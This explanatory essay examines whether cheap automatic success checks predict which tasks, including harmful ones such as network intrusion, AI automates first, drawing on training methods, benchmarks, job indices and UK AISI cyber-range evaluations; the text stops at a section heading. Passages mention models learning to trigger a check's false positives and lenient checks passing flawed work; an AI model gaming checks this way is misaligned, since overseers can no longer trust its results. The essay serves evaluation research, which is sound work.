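# Do cheap automatic success checks predict which harmful tasks AI automates first?

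## The claim, and what would count as evidence for it

Verifiability is how quickly, cheaply and reliably someone can check whether an attempt at a task succeeded. A machine can check in seconds whether a computer program runs, but finding out whether a new diet makes people healthier may take years. Several prominent AI researchers think verifiability largely predicts which tasks AI systems will master. A system can practise writing programs millions of times and learn from every result, while a system that designs diets would wait years for each result. If the claim is right, it should also hold for harmful tasks, and the people who test AI systems for dangerous abilities would know roughly which ones to test for first.

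A success check is any procedure that shows whether an attempt worked, such as a teacher marking an essay. The check is automatic when no person has to judge, as when a program compares an answer with an answer key. Automatic checks matter most to the claim because a system can learn from fewer attempts when a person has to judge each one.

### How a model learns from a check

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn by imitation, predicting text that people have written. Reinforcement learning adds practice. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* summarises the method as a cycle of sampling several answers to many questions, adjusting the model towards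 the correct answers, and repeating with the same questions.

In one common method, the score comes from a second model trained on human preferences. Lambert's example is a request to explain opportunity cost, where an answer can be more or less clear and helpful but no single version is correct. If the request is for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, a short program can pull the final number out of the model's answer, compare it with 77 and return 1 or 0. A score that comes from an automatic success check, rather than from human or model judgement, is called a verifiable reward. The check doesn't require knowing a single right answer in advance. For a coding task, the grader can run the model's program on a few cases with known results (unit tests), and many different programs may pass.

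A model can learn from an automatic check only if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails. If every attempt gets the same result, the scores give no basis for favouring one attempt over another, according to Barber and Denain, who gathered accounts from 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI. Several of those people wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Once the success rate reaches about 70%, a developer might discard the task and move on to harder ones. Mathematics and coding tasks came first, and office work such as filing expense reports or building spreadsheets is now a growth area. The grader is often a program, but it can also be a language model marking against a list of criteria, so tasks with an automatic check are less sharply separated from tasks without one than the primes example suggests.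 According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, developers now use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of all major general-purpose models, with striking results where answers are easy to verify.

Checks are useful after training too. In iterative search, someone runs a trained model many times on one problem and keeps the attempts that pass. Google's AlphaEvolve works broadly like this. For example, it has tackled the problem of finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven unit hexagons, where a computer can immediately measure any proposed arrangement. Iterative search solves only the problem it is run on, whereas reinforcement learning produces a better model, which may then do well on problems it has never seen. For a valuable open problem, though, a single solution is enough.

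### Two lists of conditions

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gave the claim its best-known form. Verifier's law holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei adds that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify, and breaks verifiability into five properties:

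1. Objective truth: people agree on what a good solution looks like.
2. Fast: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable: a computer can check many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions from worse to better, beyond a bare pass or fail.

Wei relaxes the last of these, since averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples also produces a graded score.

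Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published a shorter list in *Verifiability* in November 2025. He argues that in the 1980s the best predictor of which jobs computers would take over was whether a programmer could write down the rules. With AI, he argues, the best predictor is whether a computer can verify the result, because that determines how much a system can practise. Practice needs an environment that is resettable (the system can start a new attempt), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automated process can score each one).

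Both lists include speed and volume, but Wei's describes the check and Karpathy's mostly describes the attempt. For example, a camera can show instantly whether a tomato plant bears fruit, but each attempt to grow one from seed takes months. Wei's list can account for this if the months count as part of the check, as in the diet example. It accounts less easily for attempts that can't be undone. A company can launch its first product only once, however quickly the sales figures arrive, and only Karpathy's list rules out such a task.

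Karpathy requires only an automated process that scores attempts, whereas Wei also requires agreement about what success is and a score that tracks it closely. For example, Karpathy expects rapid progress on increasing the time people spend watching videos, which a computer can count perfectly. The count's value as a success check depends on whether watch time is the goal or a substitute check, meaning an easily computed measure that stands in for the outcome that matters.

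The claim is too loose to be called a law. Nobody has defined units in which ease of training could be proportional to verifiability. And because the claim covers only tasks that are possible to solve, a defender can always call a checkable task that AI never masters impossible. Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) that researchers have proposed, and that virtually all the popular ones have the first four properties. But Wei also remarks that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. This evidence therefore includes few hard-to-check tasks and cannot be used to show that AI does worse on them. A fair test needs both easy-to-check and hard-to-check tasks, and later attempts to measure the link in ordinary work have tried to include both.

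Preparation can also make a task easier to verify. An answer key makes competition mathematics trivial to mark, and a thorough set of tests lets people check code without reading it line by line. Wei treats this as an opportunity, but it complicates forecasting, because a task that looks hard to check today may become easy to check once someone has done this work.

### A puzzle and two hundred attempts

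Suppose a model fills in a difficult Sudoku grid correctly in 2% of its attempts. Checking a finished grid is trivial: every row, column and box must contain each digit once. If the attempts are independent of one another, the chance that all of 200 attempts fail is 0.98^200, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 0.98.

A model that is right 2% of the time on a single try is now part of a system that is right 98% of the time, though the model itself has not improved.

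This assumes that the attempts are independent. If the 2% is an average over many grids, and the model always solves a few of them and never solves the rest, extra attempts add nothing. Real problems seem to lie between these two cases. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports 10,000 attempts at each of a set of mathematics problems. For many of the problems, the right answer did turn up, but seldom. A reliable check finds these rare right answers, which picking the most common answer can easily miss.

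Now let the check make mistakes. Say it accepts every correct solution but also passes 5% of the failures. An attempt that passes although it failed is a false positive. On any one attempt, the chance of a correct answer that passes is 0.02, and the chance of a wrong answer that passes is 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.049) ≈ 0.29.

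Two hundred attempts would produce about fourteen accepted answers, four of them right and ten wrong, with nothing to tell them apart. Two thousand attempts would produce ten times as many in the same proportion. The same sum for other values shows how quickly the demands on a check rise as a task gets harder:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Accepted answers that are right, if the check passes 5% of failures | If it passes 1% | If it passes 0.1% |
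|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 2% | 29% | 67% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |

A check that is adequate for a task the model can partly do is nearly useless for a task at the limit of its ability. This complicates verifier's law, because new capabilities first appear at that limit.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same ceiling in practice. They took programs that had passed the original tests of two coding benchmarks and ran them through much more thorough tests. Programs from weaker models failed these tests more often, so much so that many weak models, even with unlimited attempts, could not match a single attempt by a strong one. When they also added a penalty for each false positive, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. They contrast unit tests with proof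 checkers, which examine every step of a formal mathematical proof and do not accept a wrong one. But Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers* that a proof checker only confirms that the formal statement has been proved, and the person who wrote that statement may have meant a different problem.

Errors in the check do less harm to training than to search. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning with a faulty check and finds that the outcome depends on the share of correct attempts that pass minus the share of wrong attempts that pass. If the difference is above zero, the model still learns, only more slowly. In the puzzle example it is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, so a check that leaves a search with 29% correct answers would barely slow training. Training averages over many attempts, and random false positives don't favour any particular wrong answer, while the result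 of a search depends entirely on the one answer it accepts.

This reassurance applies only to random errors. Gupta and Joshi conclude from a review of 58 studies that the structure of a check's errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, though they can also lower the final accuracy when the training budget is fixed. False positives that the model can learn to trigger can make progress stall or collapse, sometimes even when they are rare at the start, because training reinforces whatever passes. The people Barber and Denain interviewed ranked resistance to this kind of gaming first among the qualities of a good training task. Wei's "low noise" covers both how often a check errs and whether a model can exploit the errors, and a forecaster should consider the two separately.

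### When checking is harder than doing

An obvious objection is that checking a task is often no easier than doing it, and sometimes much harder. Wei notes that verifying the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and that testing a diet takes far longer than inventing one. Multiplying two large primes takes a moment, but deciding whether a given large number is the product of exactly two primes generally means finding its factors. A lawyer can quickly confirm a fault that someone has pointed out in a long contract, but confirming that the contract has no faults can take weeks of reading.

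The reply is that verifier's law predicts slow progress on tasks that are harder to check than to do, so such tasks are not counterexamples. Some of them also become easier to check if the answer has to include more information. For example, someone who multiplied two primes can supply the primes along with the product, and the check is then a single multiplication.

This reply is sound, but it means we can't get definite predictions from the law until someone has sorted tasks by verifiability. They have to do this before looking at how well AI performs, because otherwise every task AI succeeds at will look checkable in hindsight.

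The programmer Alperen Keles, whose earlier writing on the subject Wei recommends, gives factoring large numbers as a harder case. Few tasks are easier to check, since multiplying the proposed prime factors shows whether they produce the original number. But Keles doubts that even endless practice against this check would teach a model to factor large numbers, because a wrong answer gives no information about how wrong it is. In chess or programming, a model can usually learn something from how two failed attempts differ. Keles concludes that the useful condition is verifiable progress, which requires a check that can distinguish better failures from worse ones. Wei's fifth property is similar, but Wei weakens it by allowing averaged pass-or-fail results. A model that fails on every large number averages zero, so the average can't show whether its attempts are getting better.

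Whether a check helps also depends on the type of task, even when the checker is a language model with no answer key. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models solve problems from nine benchmarks and judge solutions. They measured the benefit as verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share the solver gets right unaided. In the puzzle example with the faulty check, the gain is 29% minus 2%, or 27 percentage points. Gains were higher for Sudoku, logic problems and school mathematics than for factual questions, where judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. The checker also had no shortcut for multiplying grids of numbers, although that task is as objective as Sudoku. Models gained little from checking their own work, since they tend to accept wrong answers that resemble their own reasoning.

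Lu and colleagues also found that tasks that are easy to solve tend to be easy to verify. If that holds widely, a simple correlation between verifiability and AI performance is weak evidence for the law, because the checkable tasks may just be easier. A test of the law has to compare tasks of similar difficulty.

### Order, speed and ceiling

Karpathy writes that verifiable tasks are easier to automate, that AI improves at them rapidly and that it may surpass the top experts at them. Each of these predictions could be true even if the others are false. Helen Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk on why AI abilities are so uneven, similarly distinguishes the order in which capabilities arrive, the time between them and how intensively people can exploit each one.

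The prediction is that AI reaches a given standard sooner on the more checkable of two tasks. Evidence against it would be AI reaching that standard first on a task with no easy automatic check, when both tasks take a skilled person about equally long. Machine translation is already an awkward case. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, in his July 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, says it had almost reached human parity nearly a decade ago. No automatic check settles whether a translation is good, but the systems had a vast stock of human translations to learn from, and imitation took them a long way. Karpathy allows for this, saying that unverifiable skills have to come from imitation or a lucky carry-over from other training. But that makes the supply of good examples a rival predictor of what comes first, possibly a better one.

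The speed prediction is that models improve faster on easy-to-check tasks once practice begins. Equal or faster gains on hard-to-check tasks, over the same years and on the same scale, would count against it. Finding a shared scale is difficult. One common choice is the time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. It requires a verdict on every attempt, so it is least available for hard-to-check tasks. The scoring method also matters. In *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, successive OpenAI models tried to reproduce an experiment. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed when scored only as reproduced or not, so the ability seemed to arrive all at once. Counting how many of 14 requirements each attempt met showed steady improvement from GPT-3.5 onwards, three years earlier. The early attempts were also so poor that a check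 would have found little difference between them, so in 2023 the task would have looked unsuitable for training with verifiable rewards. How checkable a task is for training therefore depends partly on how good the models already are.

A further prediction is that AI will end up above the best humans on checkable tasks and stay near or below them elsewhere. The reasoning is that imitation tends to lead towards the level of the examples, while a check will accept a solution that no human has found. A long plateau below expert level on a task with a fast, reliable check, despite heavy training, would count against this prediction. So would AI that clearly beat experts at a task with no such check, as rated by judges who did not know which work was whose. Wei expects AI to solve any solvable problem with all five properties within a few years of 2025.

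All three predictions face rival explanations, because checkable tasks tend to have other things in common. Toner points out that a program is text that fits into a model's input, whereas much office work depends on knowing which documents are out of date and whom to phone. Toner also notes that some work is physical and that some settings contain an adversary who wants the AI to fail. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), by Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, applies the claim to harmful tasks. Musheno gives two reasons why cyberattacks have moved ahead of biological and nuclear threats, either of which would produce that order on its own: the operations take place entirely online, and training rewards skills that are easy to validate.

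To tell whether verifiability matters separately from whether work is digital, we can look at tasks that have only one of these features. Toner mentions two. Business strategy is desk work with no good check, since years pass before anyone knows what worked. Some materials research is physical work with an automatic check, in which a robot mixes a compound and an instrument measures its transparency or density. If verifiability matters in its own right, AI should advance faster in the robotic laboratory than the distinction between digital and physical work alone would suggest. If it advances no faster there than in other physical work, that favors the digital explanation.

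### Automation and uplift

Automation means that an AI system completes a task from start to finish without human help. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI help than without it. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), safety researchers use "uplift" when considering whether the added ability creates risk, while human performance researchers use it for any measurable gain.

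Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a design that keeps the two apart. Researchers measure people working alone with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. Uplift is then a ratio,

U = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people alone).

If people alone could not do the task at all, the denominator is zero and the ratio has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning that deserves the closest scrutiny. Their second ratio, synergy, divides the joint performance by that of people alone or AI alone, whichever is better.

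Two invented cases show why the AI-alone measurement matters. Suppose people succeed at a task 10% of the time, the AI 40% and the two together 40%. Uplift is 4 and synergy is 1, because the people are only passing on the AI's work, and the task is well on the way to automation. Now suppose people succeed 10% of the time, the AI 5% and the two together 30%. Uplift is 3, but the AI rarely succeeds on its own. Actual results so far look more like the first case. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a continually updated pooled analysis of experiments, finds that on average AI help improved human performance, but the combination did not beat the better of the two alone. The improvement was larger where the AI alone was stronger than the human alone.

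Verifier's law is about training AI to do a task, so it bears most directly on automation. Automatic checks also help automation more than uplift once the AI is in use. Narayanan notes that 70% accuracy can describe an AI agent that always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks, or one that may fail at random on any of them, and that only the first is much use unsupervised. His team found that accuracy rose sharply over about two years while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. With a reliable automatic check, random failures matter less because the system can discard them and try again, as with the Sudoku grids. Without one, a person has to catch the failures, and only uplift, by definition, involves a person.

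People still have work to do even where the check is perfect. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models human effort and separates checking a result from specifying what is wanted. An automatic check removes much of the checking, but it doesn't reveal what the correct output is, and somebody still has to decide that for the new parts of a task. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) similarly separate the cost of automating a task from the cost for humans of verifying the result. They expect the first to fall much faster, which would leave a growing set of tasks that AI can carry out cheaply but nobody can afford to check. So AI may also come to perform hard-to-check tasks on its own, with unreliable results, because users accept the failures.

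For harmful tasks, the proper test of verifier's law is therefore how well AI does working alone. A trial in which novices do much better with AI on a hard-to-check task would not refute the law, but it would be a reason not to test that task last.

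## Ordinary work: two attempts to measure the link

Harmful tasks are few, and published measurements of AI performance on them are patchy. Ordinary work includes thousands of tasks, some with excellent checks and some with none, so any link between verifiability and automation should be easier to see there. Two attempts have come close to measuring this link. One scores every task in the US economy for how well it suits reinforcement learning, and the other compares how quickly AI has improved in different fields.

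### Scoring every job in America

In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) present the Reinforcement Learning (RL) Feasibility Index. They started with the 17,951 task statements, short phrases such as "prepare reports", in the US Department of Labor's database of 894 occupations. They then had a language model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, judge how feasible it would be to build a software environment in which an AI system could practise each task.

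The model first decides whether the task requires a body. If it does, as with laying stone, the task scores zero and the model goes no further. Of the 17,893 tasks with a valid result, 43.9% fail at this gate. The model rates the others from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, where 10 is ideal for reinforcement learning, and the index is

RL index = (mean of the eight scores − 1) / 9 × 100.

A task with eight scores of 1 gets 0, and a task with eight scores of 10 gets 100. The table shows invented scores for one task, a payroll clerk calculating wages from timesheets, next to the real averages for the 10,045 tasks that pass the gate.

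| Dimension | What earns a high score | Payroll task (invented) | Average task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification method | A program can settle whether the result is right | 9 | 5.2 |
| Simulability | A digital copy of the setting is cheap to make | 9 | 5.6 |
| Observability | The relevant information is all in digital form | 8 | 5.8 |
| Task variability | One instance is much like another | 7 | 4.4 |
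| Decision depth | Few decisions depend on earlier ones | 8 | 5.4 |
| Feedback density | Signals about performance are frequent and detailed | 8 | 5.9 |
| Tool access | Software can do the task without clicking through screens | 7 | 6.6 |
| Output tangibility | The task leaves something to inspect | 9 | 6.6 |

The eight payroll scores add up to 65, so their mean is 8.125 and the index is (8.125 − 1) / 9 × 100 ≈ 79. The same calculation gives 52 for the average task.

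If nobody could tell whether the wages were right, the verification score would drop from 9 to 1, but the index would fall only to 68, still far above average. Verification is one of eight equally weighted dimensions, so it can move the index by at most 12.5 points. Tomei and Klein Teeselink defend the equal weights by arguing that a task that can be verified but not simulated is no more trainable than one that can be simulated but not verified. That seems right, but it is a reason to let either weakness alone produce a low score, as the physical gate does. An average lets the other seven dimensions make up for it.

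The dimensions mostly rise and fall together. A single factor explains 69% of the variation in the eight scores, and verification, feedback density and simulability all follow it closely. The index therefore ranks desk tasks roughly by verifiability, but it can't show whether verifiability matters apart from the dimensions that vary with it.

An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by importance. Data entry keyers rank first with 76, just ahead of proofreaders and payroll clerks, and travel agents and tax preparers are also in the top ten. Among broad groups, computing and mathematics averages 56, office support 53 and construction 8. Forty-seven occupations, including dishwashers and stonemasons, score zero because all their tasks fail the gate. Dishwashing is easy to check, so the bottom of the ranking reflects the need for physical work more than the lack of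 a check. The rival explanation, that AI advances first on digital work, is therefore built into the index.

The best-known older measure, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, estimates whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. Across all occupations, the main version of that measure has a correlation of 0.91 with the new index. Much of the agreement comes from physical work, which scores low on both. When Tomei and Klein Teeselink kept only the tasks that pass the gate, the correlation fell to 0.38, and it was −0.10 for a version rated by people. These lower correlations suggest that saving a worker time is different from learning to do the work.

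Power plant operators and railroad conductors score high on the new index and low on the old one. Their work involves little text, but instruments show the result of each decision at once. Musicians and chief executives show the opposite pattern, because people disagree about what good work is or because nobody can simulate the setting. Microbiologists do too, partly because their laboratory work fails the gate. Mental health counsellors score a few points above the median on the new index, although Tomei and Klein Teeselink use the outcomes of psychotherapy as their example of contested judgement. The median is only about 29 because so many jobs are physical, so a desk job can score above it even with a very weak check.

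The index measures how trainable a task looks to AI annotators, allowing for methods that might plausibly arrive within five years. It doesn't measure what AI has automated. Two other language models ranked occupations almost identically, with correlations of about 0.97, but models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes. Tomei and Klein Teeselink also told all the models, in the scoring instructions, that reinforcement learning works best where outcomes can be verified and environments simulated. Because the index applies verifier's law to jobs, using it as evidence for the law would be circular.

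### Why a good check might bring automation forward

Tomei and Klein Teeselink draw on an economic model by Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*. In the model, doing a task generates data about it, the data makes AI more productive at the task, and firms hand the task to AI once that is cheaper than paying people. The productivity of AI at a task is

f × (data)^η, with η between 0 and 1,

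so each extra piece of data helps less than the one before. The constant f differs from task to task. One interpretation is that it reflects how quickly a task yields useful data, and Farboodi and colleagues suggest that verifiable tasks yield it faster. Tomei and Klein Teeselink credit them with the stronger claim that verifiability and frequent rewards are the main influences. Farboodi and colleagues only offer these as examples of why tasks might differ, and they don't estimate f for any real task.

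The model can still show what a poor check would do. If η is 0.5 and one task has half the f of another, the task with the lower f needs four times as much data to reach the same productivity, because the square root of four makes up for the halving. The poor check delays automation and can prevent it. AI eventually takes over both tasks if one is a poor replacement for the other, but if they can easily replace each other, firms may keep concentrating their AI on the data-rich task and leave the other to people. Data also builds up with the amount of work done, so a very common task with a poor check can overtake a rare one with an excellent check.

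Data can also spill over from one task to another, as when practice at mathematics improves reasoning elsewhere. Farboodi and colleagues prove that if chains of spillovers connect all the tasks in the economy, AI eventually takes over virtually all of them, however little data some had at the start. In the meantime, a small core of data-rich sectors may pull far ahead of the rest. How much verifiability affects the order of automation therefore depends on how well skills transfer, which is an open empirical question.

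*The Novelty Bottleneck* brings in another influence, the share of decisions in a task that an AI system can't predict from what it already knows. In one of its illustrative formulas, human effort per decision is

n(1 − 0.8v) + 0.05(1 − v) + 0.02,

where n is the novel share and v is verifiability, both between 0 and 1. A wholly familiar task with no automatic check needs 0.07 units of effort. A perfectly checkable task in which 30% of the decisions are novel needs 0.08. The coefficients are assumptions, but they show how a standard report that nobody can check automatically might take less human work than a new algorithm with a full set of tests.

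### Level and speed in different fields

Measured performance is better evidence than ratings or theory. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, first estimated time horizons for a set of software and research tasks. In July 2025 it published a wider comparison, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which uses nine existing benchmarks and driving data from Tesla.

METR needed two things for each benchmark: an estimate of how long the tasks take people, and published scores for many AI models. It then fitted a curve in which longer tasks are harder. If a model's horizon is h and a task takes a person time t, the curve amounts to

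odds of failure = e^(β × log₂(t / h)),

where β measures how much harder tasks become as they get longer. METR's typical value was 0.6, which means that doubling the length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a one-hour horizon would succeed at 50% of one-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 65% of half-hour tasks. Where a benchmark published only an overall score, METR assumed this value of β and looked for the horizon that would produce the score.

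In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and these were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen, by clicking and typing as a person would, were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate.

The two facts are compatible because, when two fields double at the same pace, a fixed ratio between them corresponds to a fixed delay. A fiftyfold gap is about 5.6 doublings (2^5.6 ≈ 50), which take just under two years at four months each. METR also estimated that computer use was about two years behind. If both fields keep doubling at the same pace, the delay will stay constant while the gap in minutes keeps widening.

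The evidence for verifier's law is mixed. The computer-use and software benchmarks both have automatic scoring, and they show similar speeds of progress, which is consistent with the law. But a forecast based only on the checks would also have put the two at similar levels, and it would have been wrong by about two years. Something else held computer use back. Poor tools may be one cause, since inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures examined on one benchmark. They can't be the only cause, because models also did badly on a second benchmark that gave them the underlying structure of each web page.

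Self-driving improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. An AI can't practise driving on real roads as fast as it can practise coding problems, so the result fits Karpathy's condition that the AI must be able to make many attempts. It also fits the view that physical work is harder for AI. The result is weak evidence about success checks because it covers only one field, METR had to use a different method for the driving data, and Tesla's system is a different kind of AI from the language models in the rest of the comparison.

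A later reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), tested how much such figures depend on assumptions about how long people take on METR's main set of tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but one plausible kind of error would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling times are therefore more reliable than the horizons, though even a 2.3-fold error is small next to a gap of 40 to 100 times.

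A ratio of horizons may also exaggerate a gap in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Computer-use horizons in early 2025 were near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range. If the same pattern holds outside software, part of the gap between computer use and the leading fields reflected little difference in ability.

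### The work that benchmarks leave out

METR acknowledges a larger problem with the comparison. Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to improve on with reinforcement learning. Researchers may also tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that the data barely covers. Like the benchmarks Wei cites, the comparison therefore includes almost no work that is hard to check. It can still show that factors besides ease of checking matter, as the computer-use gap does.

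The main measurements also favor work that is easy to check. METR chose tasks with clear success criteria that a program can evaluate, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Most jobs are less tidy, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and AI agents have done worse on METR's own messier tasks. Their performance also fell substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it with an algorithm. The agents' apparent advantage on checkable work may therefore come partly from lenient checks that pass work a person would reject.

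By May 2026 METR's tasks were too easy for the best models, and METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out that November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the new level at about a working week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is 24 times the roughly 100 minutes of early 2025, or 4.6 doublings. At the new rate those would take 16 to 17 months, so the rapid growth on checkable work has continued.

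The update also includes work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two examples. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

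Verifier's law predicts this contrast, and the evidence comes from tasks that benchmarks usually leave out. But two tasks measured at one moment show only a difference in level, with no rate of improvement, and "useful" is an all-or-nothing standard, which can hide steady progress until late. It is also unclear whether the judgement tasks were comparable in length to the software tasks that models now complete. A designer of AI evaluations needs to know what other researchers have already tried and what they would find informative, so the work may be hard for reasons besides the lack of a check.

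### Jobs since 2012

If checkable work is easier to automate, the effect might eventually appear in employment data. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, has data on a related question. Gan divides work into execution (producing a first version of something) and evaluation (judging whether it is right). A language model scored 19,265 task statements on a scale between the two. On a sample of 200, its scores correlated at 0.81 with the average of four people's ratings, although those people differed from one another by an average of 24 points out of 100.

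White-collar occupations with more execution have grown more slowly in every period since 2012. An occupation whose execution share was ten percentage points higher grew about 1.4% a year more slowly from 2016 to 2019, and again from 2022 to 2025, after the release of ChatGPT. Because this pattern existed before generative AI and didn't detectably change afterwards, it is poor evidence that AI slowed growth, though Gan notes that the data could reveal only a large change. Most of the difference is also between broad families of jobs, such as office support and health care. Among occupations in the same family, the estimate is about four-fifths smaller and no longer statistically significant.

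Other results suggest an effect of AI more strongly. The older exposure measure by Eloundou and colleagues predicts slower growth more strongly in 2022–2025 than in 2019–2022, but the earlier period includes the pandemic, and the difference from 2016–2019 is not significant. Gan also sorted occupations by how execution-heavy they were and by how much people use Anthropic's Claude for the work. Those high on both shrank by 4.6% from 2022 to 2025, while the other three groups grew. But the usage data start in late 2024, so they can't show that heavy use came before the decline. Average wages also rose faster in execution-heavy occupations than elsewhere between 2019 and 2025, which a simple fall in demand for the work does not easily explain.

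Even a clear employment effect would not settle whether cheap checks predict what AI automates first, because execution and verifiability are different properties. Gan's scale measures how much a job involves telling good output from bad, whereas verifiability is about whether a machine could do that work. Gan counts proofreaders as evaluators, since they judge text that someone else has written, yet they come second on the RL Feasibility Index. Mathematicians and floral designers are both executors, but a computer can check a formal proof and has no comparable way to check a bouquet.

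Verifiability does have a place in Gan's theory, as the share m of checking that machines can do. When there is too much output for people to check all of it,

share of output checked = m + (1 − m) × (human checking capacity / human checking needed).

If automatic checks cover 20% of the output (m = 0.2) and people can check half of the rest, 60% gets checked. If AI then doubles the output and people can check only as much as before, the share checked falls to 40%. If m is 1, it stays at 100% whatever the volume. Gan doesn't measure m across occupations, so the employment results can't show whether jobs whose work is easy to check automatically shrank first. Tomei and Klein Teeselink have verification scores that could stand in for m, and they call comparing their index with observed automation a natural next step.

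## Hacking in test networks: a clear check and fast progress

Breaking into a computer network is the harmful task that most resembles the coding problems models are already trained on. It happens entirely on computers, and success is easy to confirm. Testers can also safely measure how well models do it in a cyber range, a simulated network that belongs to no real company. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has tracked their hacking ability since 2023. It began with questions in a chat, moved on to short exercises and now uses whole simulated networks.

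### What counts as getting in

Testers place a protected item, such as a random string of letters, where only a successful intruder could reach it. The AI system succeeds if it produces the string, or the output of a command that only an intruder could have run, and fails otherwise. No expert has to review the attempt, and guessing is hopeless because a string of 16 random letters has about 4 × 10^22 possible values.

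This check does well on four of Wei's five properties, with one reservation about noise:

| Property | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | High | The string matches or it doesn't |
| Fast | High | The comparison takes less than a second, though the attempt may take hours |
| Scalable | High | A program can compare any number of strings |
| Low noise | High against luck, lower against shortcuts | An attempt can reach the string in a way that the testers did not mean to allow |
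| Continuous reward | Low | The result is pass or fail, unless the testers can also count the steps on the way |

The unit tests that score programming tasks let through many more wrong answers than the checks in these hacking exercises, as Stroebl and colleagues found. So if verifier's law is right, AI should be improving at the exercises at least about as fast as at programming.

### A doubling time that kept shrinking

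AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures progress on short exercises that each test particular hacking skills in isolation. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the exercises and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It calculated each model's time horizon at a success rate of 80%, a stricter standard than the usual 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. If hacking tasks get harder with length at the rate METR typically found elsewhere, its 50% horizon would be about 80 minutes.

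In November 2025 AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every 8 months, which is 2.8-fold growth in a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth in a year. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

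The February estimate does not depend on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time gives doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The newest results are harder to interpret because the exercises have become too easy. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The exercises can show that Mythos Preview beat the trend, but not by how much. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. This keeps models comparable over time but understates what the newer ones can do. Without the limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

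AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months on METR's software tasks, over about the same period and at the same 80% standard. Hacking and programming have thus improved at nearly the same pace, as verifier's law would predict for two tasks with good automatic checks. But the pace would also match if hacking relied mostly on programming skill. The trend shows fast progress on tasks with good checks, but it doesn't show that the checks caused it, because neither set of tasks includes work that is hard to check.

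### The Last Ones

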